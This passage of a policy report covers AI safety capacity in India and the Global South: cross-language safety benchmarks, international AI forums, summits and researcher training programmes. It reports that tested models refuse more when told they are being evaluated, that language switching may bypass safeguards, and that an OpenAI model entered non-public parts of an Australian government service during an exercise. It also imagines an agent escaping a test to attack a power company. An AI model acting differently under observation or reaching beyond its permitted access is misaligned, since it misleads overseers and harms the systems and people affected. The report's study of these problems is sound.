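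In the benchmark, a model's answers to the same prompt received the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. This measure is very strict because one different label in 12 counts as disagreement. If a model had an 85% chance of giving its usual kind of answer in each language, independently of the others, all 12 would match only about 14% of the time.

The rates of unsafe answers are a better guide to risk than the 12.8% figure, because a model's answers can receive different labels across languages without any of them being harmful. For example, a model might refuse a question in Hindi and give a harmless answer in Odia. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri conclude that users could bypass safeguards by switching languages. They cite a question about whether Brahmins are superior to other castes, where the answers were labelled unsafe in Hindi but safe or ambiguous in Odia. But those labels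 mean that the Hindi answer was the harmful one.

All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and some were small or outdated even then. The results therefore show that safeguards can vary across Indian languages, but not how much they vary in the best models of December 2026.

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a newer study, offers another reason for caution about such tests. Garg, Mitra and colleagues, mostly at the Birla Institute of Technology and Science in Pilani, gave four open models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. They put a short note before each request. Some notes didn't mention testing, and others described the conversation as a scored safety evaluation.

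Mentioning the evaluation raised refusals of harmful requests by 14.4 percentage points in the Indian languages and 10.6 points in English. It also raised refusals of harmless requests in the Indian languages from 6.9% to 11.3%. To check whether the models were only reacting to being watched, Garg and colleagues compared a note saying that answers were logged to improve the service with one saying that an AI safety team would review the logs. The second note raised refusals of harmful requests by 4.6 points more than the first, even though it did not use the word "test".

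A model that recognises a safety test may therefore look safer than it is for an ordinary Tamil speaker. The study covered only medium-sized open models with reasoning turned off, so larger models might react differently. It still shows that researchers at an Indian university can examine a problem that also concerns AISI and the frontier developers, without special access to a model.

### Courses and first jobs

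Carnegie India offers one of the few full-time entry-level posts in technology policy. Its Young Ambassadors spend a year in New Delhi working with the think tank's scholars on research and events. They receive a monthly stipend and a relocation allowance. The listing *Young Ambassador, Technology and Society Program, Carnegie India* had an April 2026 deadline and included a preference for candidates from outside the biggest cities. AI is only one possible subject, alongside cybersecurity, space, semiconductors and digital public services. The listing doesn't include the number of places or any information about what earlier participants went on to do.

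AI Safety India, a volunteer group, offers a more specialised but much less secure route. It announced a free online course, to start in June 2025, for people with no background in AI safety. Participants were to study technical safety and governance for six to ten hours a week, then complete a supervised project. The organisers hoped to attract more than 100 people and later run an in-person research fellowship in India.

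AI Safety India struggled to fund its training course. In *Fundamentals of Safe AI*, an application on Manifund's grants platform, the group asked for at least $6,710, including $6,000 for software such as video calls and messaging. That minimum would have left every teacher and organiser unpaid, while a budget of $34,210 would have paid them. The application raised nothing. There are no published figures for how many people completed the course or found work in the field.

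Indian organisers also try to coordinate with one another. On 4 February 2026, two weeks before the summit, they held an online meeting for researchers, practitioners and community builders. The page for BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety and Governance Virtual Event* shows 107 registrations and an agenda of short talks and networking. The number suggests real interest but doesn't measure attendance, and many registrants may have had other full-time jobs. The organisers published no list of decisions or new projects from the meeting.

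Some students enter AI safety through ordinary degree projects. For *Developing AI Safety Benchmarks and Databases in the Indian Context*, Basotia and Kashyap, advised by three professors, collected examples of AI harms in education and lending and built a bias test for education. Such projects need little money and can teach both technical and policy skills, but graduates who want to continue still need funding.

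### Why India has few safety policy specialists

The best-supported explanation for why India has so few specialists in AI safety policy is that few organisations pay people to do this work full-time. The September 2025 estimate of the world's AI safety workers found no dedicated Indian organisation, AI Safety India relied on volunteers, and the government had not formally set up its institute by December 2026. A shortage of technical workers cannot explain the gap, since India's software industry employs millions of people. A lack of interest does not seem to explain it either, since the government turned down most of the safety projects proposed to it.

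There is also good evidence of emigration, but mainly among elite technical researchers. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. In 2019, nearly all of those who took their first degree in India had gone abroad. By 2022, one-fifth had stayed to work in India. These figures are old, and they leave out lawyers, officials and most engineers.

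Newer evidence is less direct. A speaker at a discussion described in Atlantic Council's *How India’s AI talent playbook can provide a blueprint* estimated that the world has about 10,000 elite AI researchers and engineers, a group dominated by the US and China, and thought India's strength lay in applied work and services. This is consistent with continued emigration but does not measure it. Losing top researchers probably makes it harder for India to build a team that can test frontier models. Emigration explains much less of the shortage of people who could write an incident-reporting rule or question a company's safety claims, since most of India's engineers and lawyers stay.

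CIO and Leader's *AI hiring is surging across India, but a skills crisis is emerging* reports that 14% of Indian job advertisements mentioned AI in January 2026, up from 8.9% a year earlier. Graduates with AI skills can therefore choose among many permanent jobs, while safety policy posts often last a year or pay nothing. This probably draws people away from safety policy, but the hiring figures do not show how many would have chosen it if pay and job security had been similar.

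The effect of foreign funding is the least certain. Several of these organisations have foreign backers or partners: Carnegie India has an American parent, CeRAI has Google and Ericsson, and BlueDot presented the organisers' meeting. Indian philanthropists also fund AI work. AI4Bharat acknowledges a grant from the EkStep Foundation and Nilekani Philanthropies, both linked to the Infosys co-founder Nandan Nilekani, to build Indian-language data, models and tools. Indian donors have so far been more visible in language technology than in safety policy. Policy groups that rely on foreign donors also face a legal risk, because Indian non-profits need government permission to receive foreign donations and the government can withdraw it.

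## Who has a seat in international bodies on AI safety

In 2024 a United Nations (UN) advisory body chose seven prominent AI governance initiatives from outside the UN and counted how many of them each country had joined. Seven countries had joined all seven, and 118 had joined none. The count in the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) covers:

- the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries (2019)
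- the AI principles of the G20, a group of large economies (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI treaty (2022–2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial statement (2024)

Only Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US are in every initiative. These are the members of the G7, so no other country could have joined all the initiatives on this list. A country outside both the G7 and the G20 could have joined five at most. The choice of initiatives therefore explains much of why only these seven countries are in all of them.

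The 118 are better evidence of unequal participation, because they did not join even the initiatives open to them. Nearly all are in Africa, Asia or Latin America:

| UN regional group | Countries | In none of the seven initiatives | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
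| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |

The count does not show why a country is absent. Britain chose whom to invite to Bletchley, but countries outside the OECD can adopt its AI principles, and some governments may have lacked the staff or interest to do so. According to slides by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, nine of the 118 are among the world's top 60 AI nations, so the other 109 probably had few specialists to send.

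The advisory body's count excludes the two 2024 UN General Assembly resolutions on AI, the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and regional agreements. It also doesn't treat a country as taking part just because it belongs to the EU or the African Union. All forms of participation count equally, so a government that helped to write a text scores the same as one that only signed it. The count stops in mid-2024, but UN Geneva (2025) was still using it in September 2025.

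India appears to have joined four of the seven: the G20 principles, the Global Partnership's declaration, and the Bletchley and Seoul texts. China appears to have joined only two, the G20 principles and the Bletchley text, so a low score does not always mean a country has little influence over AI.

Only one of the seven initiatives, the Council of Europe's, led to a binding treaty. The treaty will apply to the countries that ratify it, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not deal specifically with frontier models. None of the forums below can bind a country or a company.

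| Forum | Who belongs | Who chooses | Output | India's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Network | Nine countries and the EU | Existing members; the US picked the founders | Joint tests, guidance for evaluators | Not a member |
| AI summits | Governments and companies | The host | Declarations, voluntary commitments | Host in 2026 |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | UN General Assembly | Yearly report | One expert |
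| UN dialogue | All UN members | Open to all | Summary by the chairs | Can take part |
| International AI Safety Report | Experts and a panel of national nominees | A chair whom the UK appointed; governments | Scientific review | Has contributed |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Signatories join voluntarily | Promises on testing and alerts | Unclear |
| US-China channel | The US and China | The two presidents | Incident alerts, talks | Outside |

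### The International Network

Of these forums, the International Network is the most closely involved in testing models. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. None are from Latin America, South Asia or the Middle East, and Kenya is the only member that is not a high-income economy.

The US convened the Network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members adopted the present name, which leaves out "safety", and Britain became the coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the name change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The change is also consistent with the American institute's renaming six months earlier.

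The coordinator organises the members' work and leads the writing of guidance, but has no authority over the other members. Holding the post did not protect Britain's access to models when the White House intervened in June 2026.

The Network's members have different aims. The British government emphasises public trust and the adoption of AI. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says CAISI's purpose in the Network is to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that CAISI will advocate for US interests there. China is unlikely to join a group whose founder describes it this way.

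The Network has run three joint tests. The first was a pilot in November 2024, in which the US, the UK and Singapore tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1. The second was Singapore's multilingual exercise. The third tested AI agents, with Singapore leading the work on data leaks and fraud and the UK leading the work on cybersecurity. The tests let institutes find out why two teams get different results from the same model. They do not give members early access to frontier models, which each government still has to negotiate for itself.

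In February 2026 the Network published a list of points on which its members agree. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, evaluators should decide what a test is for before designing it, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They should choose whether to measure a model's best possible performance or its performance in ordinary use, and set up the test accordingly. Even a team with little money should read some of the model's output to check that nothing went wrong. Results should include estimates of uncertainty and a summary that policymakers can understand.

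Another recommendation on the list is to consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from place to place. This matches the findings of Singapore's earlier exercise, so Singapore, one of the Network's smaller members, may have influenced the common text.

The members did not settle whether every test should start from a theory of how the model could cause harm, or how much evaluators should publish about dangerous abilities. They agreed that testers should examine whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, but not on how to do it. NIST calls the result a "preliminary consensus" and describes it as covering automated evaluations, which is a narrower claim than the "international consensus" in AISI's title.

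The Network finished its first full guidance document around the time of a meeting in Seoul in the summer of 2026. The document advises independent evaluators on choosing benchmarks, getting the best performance out of a model and keeping records. UK AISI describes it as building on existing publications, especially one from NIST. American methods therefore influence the Network even though Britain coordinates it. In a companion paper, Canada's institute argued for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and methods, while withholding data on weapons and techniques for defeating safeguards. The members plan to work on AI agents next.

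India is not on the Network's membership lists of December 2025, February 2026 or summer 2026, although the members planned to meet at the New Delhi summit. There is no public record of the Network inviting India, or of India applying or declining an invitation. The lack of a working institute does not by itself explain India's absence, because Australia and Kenya joined without one.

The disadvantage to India of staying outside is limited because the guidance is public and Indian evaluators can use it immediately. But India has no part in deciding what the next document covers, and its specialists don't get the practice that Kenyan and Singaporean staff have gained from the joint tests.

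### The summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The AI summits have no permanent members or secretariat. Each host decides whom to invite and what to discuss, so the agenda has changed with the host.

| Summit | Countries endorsing the main text, besides the EU | US | UK | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
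| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

India is the only one of these four countries to have endorsed all four texts. The Bletchley Declaration warned that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. France, which hosted the Paris summit with India as co-chair, gave more attention to investment and public benefits. The US and the UK refused to sign the Paris statement. The UK objected that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not do enough on national security.

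The New Delhi summit was the first in the series to be held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). News reports give different numbers of endorsers for its declaration because countries kept joining. *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (IANS, 2026) lists 88 endorsers on 21 February and 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. The 91 endorsers are 89 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

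The endorsers include Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine as well as the US and China. Twelve are African, twice as many as had joined any of the seven initiatives in the UN count. South Africa is not an endorser, and neither is Nigeria, which had signed at Bletchley.

So many governments could sign the declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) partly because it doesn't require them to spend money, pass a law, test a model or report an incident. The signatories mostly "take note of" or "recognize" voluntary projects, including a charter on wider access to AI resources, a collection of successful uses of AI, a network of scientific institutions and principles for retraining workers.

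The passage on "Secure and Trusted AI" supports industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the declaration.

### The safety working group in New Delhi

Much of the safety work at India's AI summit took place in Balaraman Ravindran's working group on safe and trusted AI, which Brazil and Japan co-chaired. Governments and international organisations took part, but companies did not. In *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), a Carnegie India podcast interview, Ravindran recalls that the three chairs never disagreed about the substance, because they all wanted to keep regulation from holding back the use of AI.

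The group's first product, the Trusted AI Commons, is an online collection of benchmarks, testing methods and advice, especially for places with little data or computing power. A health ministry in Senegal, for example, could look there for a way to test a medical chatbot in a local language. India is to host the collection, and the OECD has agreed to point its users to it. But governments did not promise enough money for the Commons to develop new tools, so for now it can only gather existing ones.

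The second product, a guidance note on AI governance, has the support of 22 countries, about a quarter of those that endorsed the declaration. It lists issues that a national AI policy should address, including computing power, training and regulation, and leaves each government to decide how to handle them. Ravindran thinks almost none of the 22 would have supported a more prescriptive text.

Frontier developers made separate voluntary commitments at the summit to take the Global South into account and to publish figures on how people use their models. Two companies declined to sign. Ravindran values the usage figures because a government cannot plan for job losses without knowing which industries are adopting AI. The commitments do not replace the Seoul promises on severe risks, and they do not give any government the right to test a model.

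### The dispute over frontier risks

Critics, particularly in the Western press, complained that New Delhi had set aside frontier risks in favour of access and development. Some observers approved of the change. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) called it "a decisive shift from focusing on theoretical hazards to spreading AI’s benefits".

Ravindran replied that more than 60% of the summit's events had dealt with safety or related matters. His related matters include access to AI and cooperation across borders, and he counts job losses as a safety issue, so the figure is a poor measure of how much time the summit gave to cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control.

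He also defended the choice of emphasis. AI could improve basic healthcare, schooling and government services in much of the Global South, and he thinks it would be wrong to start discussions of AI there with a tiny chance of human extinction. He thinks countries should encourage the use of AI and work out the necessary protections as it spreads. He also believes people will not use a system unless they can see that it is safe.

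This answer is reasonable for a government deciding whether to put a chatbot in its clinics, but less convincing for cyberattacks, which can reach a hospital in Dhaka even if the hospital doesn't use AI.

Within two months of the summit, Anthropic announced Mythos, which strengthened the critics' case. Ravindran said in June that people had not really expected the model's hacking abilities, and that India had to rely on foreign models for such abilities because it had concentrated on other uses of AI. He still expects a new balance in which every programmer checks code with such tools before releasing it.

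The two sides are partly arguing about the meaning of safety. The Delhi summit did a fair amount of safety work in the broad sense and involved countries that had never taken part before, but its official results contain very little on safety in the narrow sense. Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. Ravindran hopes it will keep the focus on the Global South and bring firmer promises of resources.

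### The UN panel and dialogue

The 2024 advisory body proposed several new institutions, including a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a fund and a network to train officials. World leaders approved the panel and the dialogue in principle that September in the Global Digital Compact. For funding, they only asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options". The UN therefore moved faster to include poorer countries in the discussion than to fund the expertise they need to take part.

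The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to two, with the US and Paraguay against. Members serve three-year terms as individuals, not as government representatives. The Compact calls for "balanced geographic representation", and no country may have more than two members, so the US and China can together hold at most four of the 40 seats. The members include Ravindran and Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*.

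The panel writes a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, without recommending particular policies. It covers only non-military uses. Its members can summarise published research but have no power to demand data from companies or test models. American opposition makes voluntary help from American developers less certain.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, is open to all 193 UN members. Companies, researchers and civil society groups also take part. The 118 countries that were in none of the earlier initiatives can speak there on the same terms as G7 members. The chairs then write a non-binding summary. The next meeting is due in New York in 2027.

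A stronger UN body is a long way off. Participants in the advisory body's consultations argued that monitoring and enforcement would first require a treaty, and that nobody had yet made the case for giving an institution such powers over AI.

### The International AI Safety Report

Britain commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at the Bletchley summit and chose Bengio to lead it. AISI hosts the staff who support the writers. About 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominate someone to an advisory panel that comments on drafts. The panel includes nominees from countries outside the International Network, such as Brazil, India, Nigeria and China. The independent experts who write the report have the final say over its content.

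A nominee can point out, for example, that a draft leaves out evidence from Indian hospitals, but cannot make the writers change it. This limit protects the report from governments that would like to soften its findings, and it makes a seat on the panel most valuable to a country whose nominee knows the research well. The US backed the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one, although most of the companies whose models the report discusses are American.

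Ravindran, who has contributed to the report, recommends the previous edition and disagrees with many things in the current one. He did not explain why in the interview. The previous edition's coverage of bias and privacy is closer to the subjects he emphasised in New Delhi.

### The Paris Call and Britain's G20 plan

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

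The companies' signatures matter more than those of most countries because the companies have the models and usually learn of an incident first. If OpenAI keeps its promise, other signatories will hear about serious failures that they could not have discovered themselves. But the phrase "where appropriate" lets each company decide when outsiders may test its models.

Britain wants to use a larger forum, the G20, where it will hold the presidency in 2027 and plans to seek a "Manchester Compact". The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. On 30 November, Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI.

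The G20 would bring together members including the US, China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and the African Union. India would therefore have a seat in these negotiations by right, whereas it would need the agreement of its members to join the International Network.

However, the G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on 19 November President Trump opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI. A compact that Washington would accept may be as voluntary as the Delhi declaration. A long negotiation could also delay Britain's AI bill, because Burnham wants to leave it until afterwards.

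### The US-China safety channel

The US and China, the two countries with the most advanced models, have begun to deal with each other directly on AI. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents. In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Wu (2026) reports that some experts thought such steps important even though the summit produced no major breakthrough, because working groups can keep problems from escalating.

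*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the US-China talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calling them an "AI Dialogue". Both governments promised another exchange in or by November.

On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to use their talks to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to avoid misunderstandings between the two systems. China did not mention testing before release in its public summary.

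The channel still has no public rules for its basic operation. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff it, which incidents the governments should report or what either should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compared the channel with the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. He warned that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack. If an American AI agent escaped a test and broke into a Chinese power company, for example, Beijing would need to know quickly whether anyone had ordered it to do so.

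Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he expected distrust to slow even that.

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific AI safety mechanism, and two days before the meeting the governments had not announced a separate date for the November dialogue, so it is unclear whether officials have held a working session. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expected the presidents to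 meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December, with their disputes over AI chips and export controls still unresolved.

### India's objection to rules made by two countries

Indian experts had objected to being left out even before the Washington agreement. In June, when the interviewer remarked that a small number of countries control the most capable models, Ravindran corrected her: "Two countries. Two countries." He thinks governments, more than companies, will decide who gets access, so India should raise the matter directly with Washington and Beijing. He also thinks India should try to join the two leading countries if it can, not only negotiate for fair access to their models, but he admitted he had no good answer on how to do this.

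The complaint became more pressing in the autumn. Less than two weeks after the US and China announced their channel, officials and researchers discussed AI safety at a conference in New Delhi. Business Standard headlined its report *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*.

The strongest practical reason for that demand is that incidents also affect countries other than the US and China. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia belongs to the International Network, but the US-China agreement would not have required anyone to warn it, and would not require a warning to India if a model entered an Indian system in the same way.

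## Programmes that train and fund researchers outside the West

A government with a seat in an international body still needs specialists to advise its delegate. People usually enter AI safety policy in five steps: an introductory course, a mentored research project, a full-time fellowship, a paid post and a role advising government. Someone in Lagos or Delhi can complete the first two steps from home. The fellowship often requires moving to London, Cambridge or Berkeley, and few employers in Africa, South Asia or Latin America offer a paid post afterwards.

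### The five steps

Introductory courses are the easiest to join. BlueDot Impact's online courses are free and take 25 to 40 hours, in one intensive week or part-time. Evening classes on British time are easier to attend from Africa than from Asia. In winter, 6 pm in London is 7 pm in Lagos and 9 pm in Nairobi, but 11:30 pm in Delhi. Evening classes on American time are harder to attend from Africa, since 6 pm in San Francisco is 3 am in Lagos. BASE (Black in AI Safety and Ethics), which trains Black researchers, runs its reading group twice a week, at one time for North America and another for West and East Africa.

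Language and travel make programmes harder to attend for people outside London. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, BAISH (2026), asks for a good level of English even for a course that meets in person in Argentina. ML4Good (2026) teaches all its residential bootcamps in English. Participants pay for their own travel, with some help available within the bootcamp's region, so a student from São Paulo might have to pay for the flight to a bootcamp in France.

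Mentored projects are also open to people working from home. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) pairs each participant with an experienced researcher for three months. *Mentor* (2025), a notice recruiting for SPAR, describes it as a volunteer programme that takes 5 to 20 hours a week, which suits people with savings or a flexible job. Participants may also need to pay for computing. Gelves (2026), in *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, describes a research weekend where the internet was unreliable and people used their own mobile data and paid for their own computing.

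Fellowships pay a stipend but usually require people to move. The *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* (2026) from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) offers £12,000 for three months in London, help with travel and a three-month work visa. ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists £10,000 for ten weeks in Cambridge, plus visas and travel, but fellows have to find their own housing. A Londoner can accept either offer and start work, while an applicant in Nairobi who hears from GovAI in October has about three months to get a visa and has to stay in the country of application for part of that time.

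Some of the best-paid fellowships are closed to most foreigners. For its 2026 fellowship, Anthropic required applicants to have the right to work in the US, UK or Canada and to be in that country during the programme, and it did not sponsor visas for fellows. The fellowship pays $3,850 a week for four months, and over 40% of earlier fellows received a full-time job offer. Fellows mainly use open models and public tools, so a researcher in Nairobi could do much of the same work. Anthropic does sponsor visas for ordinary staff, but Kenyan applicants would have to compete for those jobs without having done the fellowship. Its separate Anthropic Institute fellowship has the same eligibility rule.

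Other programmes are more flexible. OpenAI's fellowship lets people work remotely. AI Safety South Africa's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* (2025) presents a programme in Cape Town as an option for foreigners who face strict visa rules elsewhere. However, YouthHubAfrica reports that Impact Academy, which places fellows with AI safety organisations, adjusts their pay based on where they live.

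Paid AI safety jobs are scarce in the countries where these local groups work. BAISH's *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow* lists at least five members, including directors, who work full-time in AI safety. The employers it names, such as Apart Research and 80,000 Hours, are all foreign. Condor Camp trained 24 people in South Africa in November 2024 and surveyed them before and after. By the end, fewer participants were worried about their knowledge or contacts, but the number worried about funding had risen from five to ten.

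In London, a fellowship can lead directly to government work. GovAI has lent researchers to the British science department and the OECD, and AISI has proposed projects for its fellows. A foreign fellow may not qualify for a job at AISI, because some posts there have residence requirements. Organisers elsewhere have to build contacts with officials themselves. AI Safety Nigeria's *Learn & Launch* reports that the head of NITDA, the government's IT agency, gave the main speech at the group's first summit. Such contacts could help a trained Nigerian find advisory work.

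### Size, cost and reported results

| Programme | People | Money per person | Main funders | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot courses | Over 10,000 in total | Free to students | Unclear | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months |
| SPAR | 309 in autumn 2025 | Unpaid | Unclear | Publications and some job offers |
| BASE | 40 planned | $1,250 sought | Small donors | 20 trained in the first cohort |
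| GovAI fellowship | 81 in 2025 | £12,000 stipend, plus travel | Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and others | About 60% in AI governance a year later |
| ERA fellowship | 30–35 planned for early 2027 | £10,000 stipend, plus visa and travel | Unclear | Names of alumni and their employers |
| Cape Town fellowship | 10 in 2026 | About $20,500 for all costs | Cooperative AI Foundation and others | Research projects and a public showcase |
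| AI Safety Argentina | 6 in 2025 | About $12,800 | Open Philanthropy | A second round for 15 people |
| Bogotá research weekend | 33 in 2026 | $104, with organisers unpaid | Apart Research | 25 people submitted a report |
| AI Safety East Africa | 40 in 2025 | No outside money | Its founders | 22 completed the course |

The Cape Town fellowship costs almost 200 times as much per person as the Bogotá weekend, mainly because it lasts three months and pays people to do research full-time. The Argentine figure is based on the assumption that one $77,000 grant paid for the first round alone.

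### Remote programmes

BlueDot had 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022 and trained 3,500 people in 2024. It has raised $71 million, about $7,000 for each person who has taken a course. The courses probably cost much less per person, because the money also pays for grants, in-person programmes and expansion. Most of BlueDot's staff work in San Francisco and London.

SPAR reaches more countries than any other mentored programme described here. Kairos' *Accelerating AI safety talent at scale* reports 80 projects and 309 participants in 55 countries for autumn 2025, an average of fewer than six people per country. The total does not show how many lived outside the West or worked on policy. By spring 2026 SPAR was offering more than 130 projects, including some on governance. Kairos also supports organisers of university AI safety groups, who came from only 11 countries in autumn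 2025. Students in many of the other countries may therefore have a mentor online but no funded group nearby.

BASE's programme shrank when funding did not arrive. It originally planned to spend $350,950 over six months and train about 30 fellows, with stipends of $4,800 each. BASE's *Creating a Stronger Pipeline into Technical AI Safety Research* later reported income of about $15,000 over 12 months, including $10,000 from one donor. BASE still trained 20 people in its first cohort. Its new budget of $50,000 for 40 people includes $8,800 for stipends, or $220 each if BASE divides it equally.

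The next BASE cohort will add weekend classes at FAR Labs, a workspace in Berkeley, while keeping an online option. Participants in California will get more in-person help than those in Accra or Nairobi. The curriculum is mostly technical, so it prepares people more for testing models than for writing rules.

### Residential programmes in Britain and the US

GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* counts 18,000 applications and 81 seasonal fellows, or about one place for every 220 applications, though the director's foreword gives 74 fellows. GovAI held two rounds of the fellowship in London and one in Washington, and expected about 100 fellows in 2026. It spent $11.9 million in 2025 on all its work, including research, so the cost of each fellow is unclear.

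Neither GovAI nor ERA gives a full breakdown of its participants by nationality. ERA has supported more than 200 researchers from over 30 countries since 2021, although until 2024 many worked on subjects other than AI, such as nuclear security and climate change. The talent section of GovAI's annual report describes fellows' later jobs but not their nationalities.

Only two of the 26 biographies in ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* clearly mention a degree or government work in a lower- or middle-income country. James Chai advised Malaysia's economy minister, and Shruti Sharma has a master's degree from India and has worked there. Most of the others list American or European universities and employers. Some of these fellows may have grown up elsewhere, so the biographies are rough evidence of where fellows have studied and worked, not of their nationality.

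Visa support helps a foreign fellow get to Britain but does not guarantee a job there. If a London institute offers a job to a Kenyan fellow on a three-month visa, the fellow would usually need a new visa to accept it, which a British fellow would not. American programmes can be more generous with living costs. MATS (2026), the Berkeley-based fellowship, offers $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel.

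### Local programmes in Africa, Asia and Latin America

AI Safety South Africa ran the Cape Town fellowship from January to April 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that about one in 100 applicants got a place. The ten fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the US and Switzerland. Their mentors included researchers at Google DeepMind and MIT. The fellows studied subjects such as how AI agents cooperate and when they should share private information.

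According to *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* (2025), stipends were $3,000 a month and took up almost half the planned budget. The group had more backing than most local organisers. It received $117,000 from Open Philanthropy for general costs and $134,000 from AISI for research on evaluations, so some British government money for testing reaches Africa. PIBBSS (2026), a research organisation that helped with the first fellowship, scheduled its own fellowship in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027.

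Kenyan organisers work with much smaller sums. ILINA (2024) offers a 12-week seminar for African undergraduates, in person in Nairobi or online, and some alumni have gone on to GovAI's fellowship. ILINA later sought a $12,000 stipend for each junior research fellow, to match what other fellowships pay. AI Safety East Africa, a volunteer group, had more than 150 applicants from across the region in 2025 but could take only 40. It then asked for at least $500 for administration and communication tools, and up to $5,000 to also help learners finish their research projects.

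Nigeria has at least two AI safety groups. AI Safety Nigeria started a monthly training series in December 2025 and set up reading groups at two universities, relying mainly on its founders, volunteers and donated help. Its budget includes bus fares for students. ASH Nigeria has a leadership team of six and wants African researchers and officials to be well represented at the 2027 summit in Geneva.

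Argentina has come closest to offering a complete local route into AI safety research. BAISH has put over 80 people through courses and helped 20 members get into outside training programmes. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Argentina* (2025) records a $77,000 grant for a six-month research scholarship at the University of Buenos Aires. Students who finish an introductory course can therefore do a mentored project without leaving the city.

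The next step is harder because BAISH depends on 16 volunteers. Its earlier grants could not pay salaries, so its directors paid for some part-time staff themselves. A senior post would cost $3,000 a month, and a recent $27,000 grant is enough for one and a half such posts for six months. With $45,000, BAISH could also hire someone to lead its governance work, which it hopes to develop into a think tank that advises Argentine politicians.

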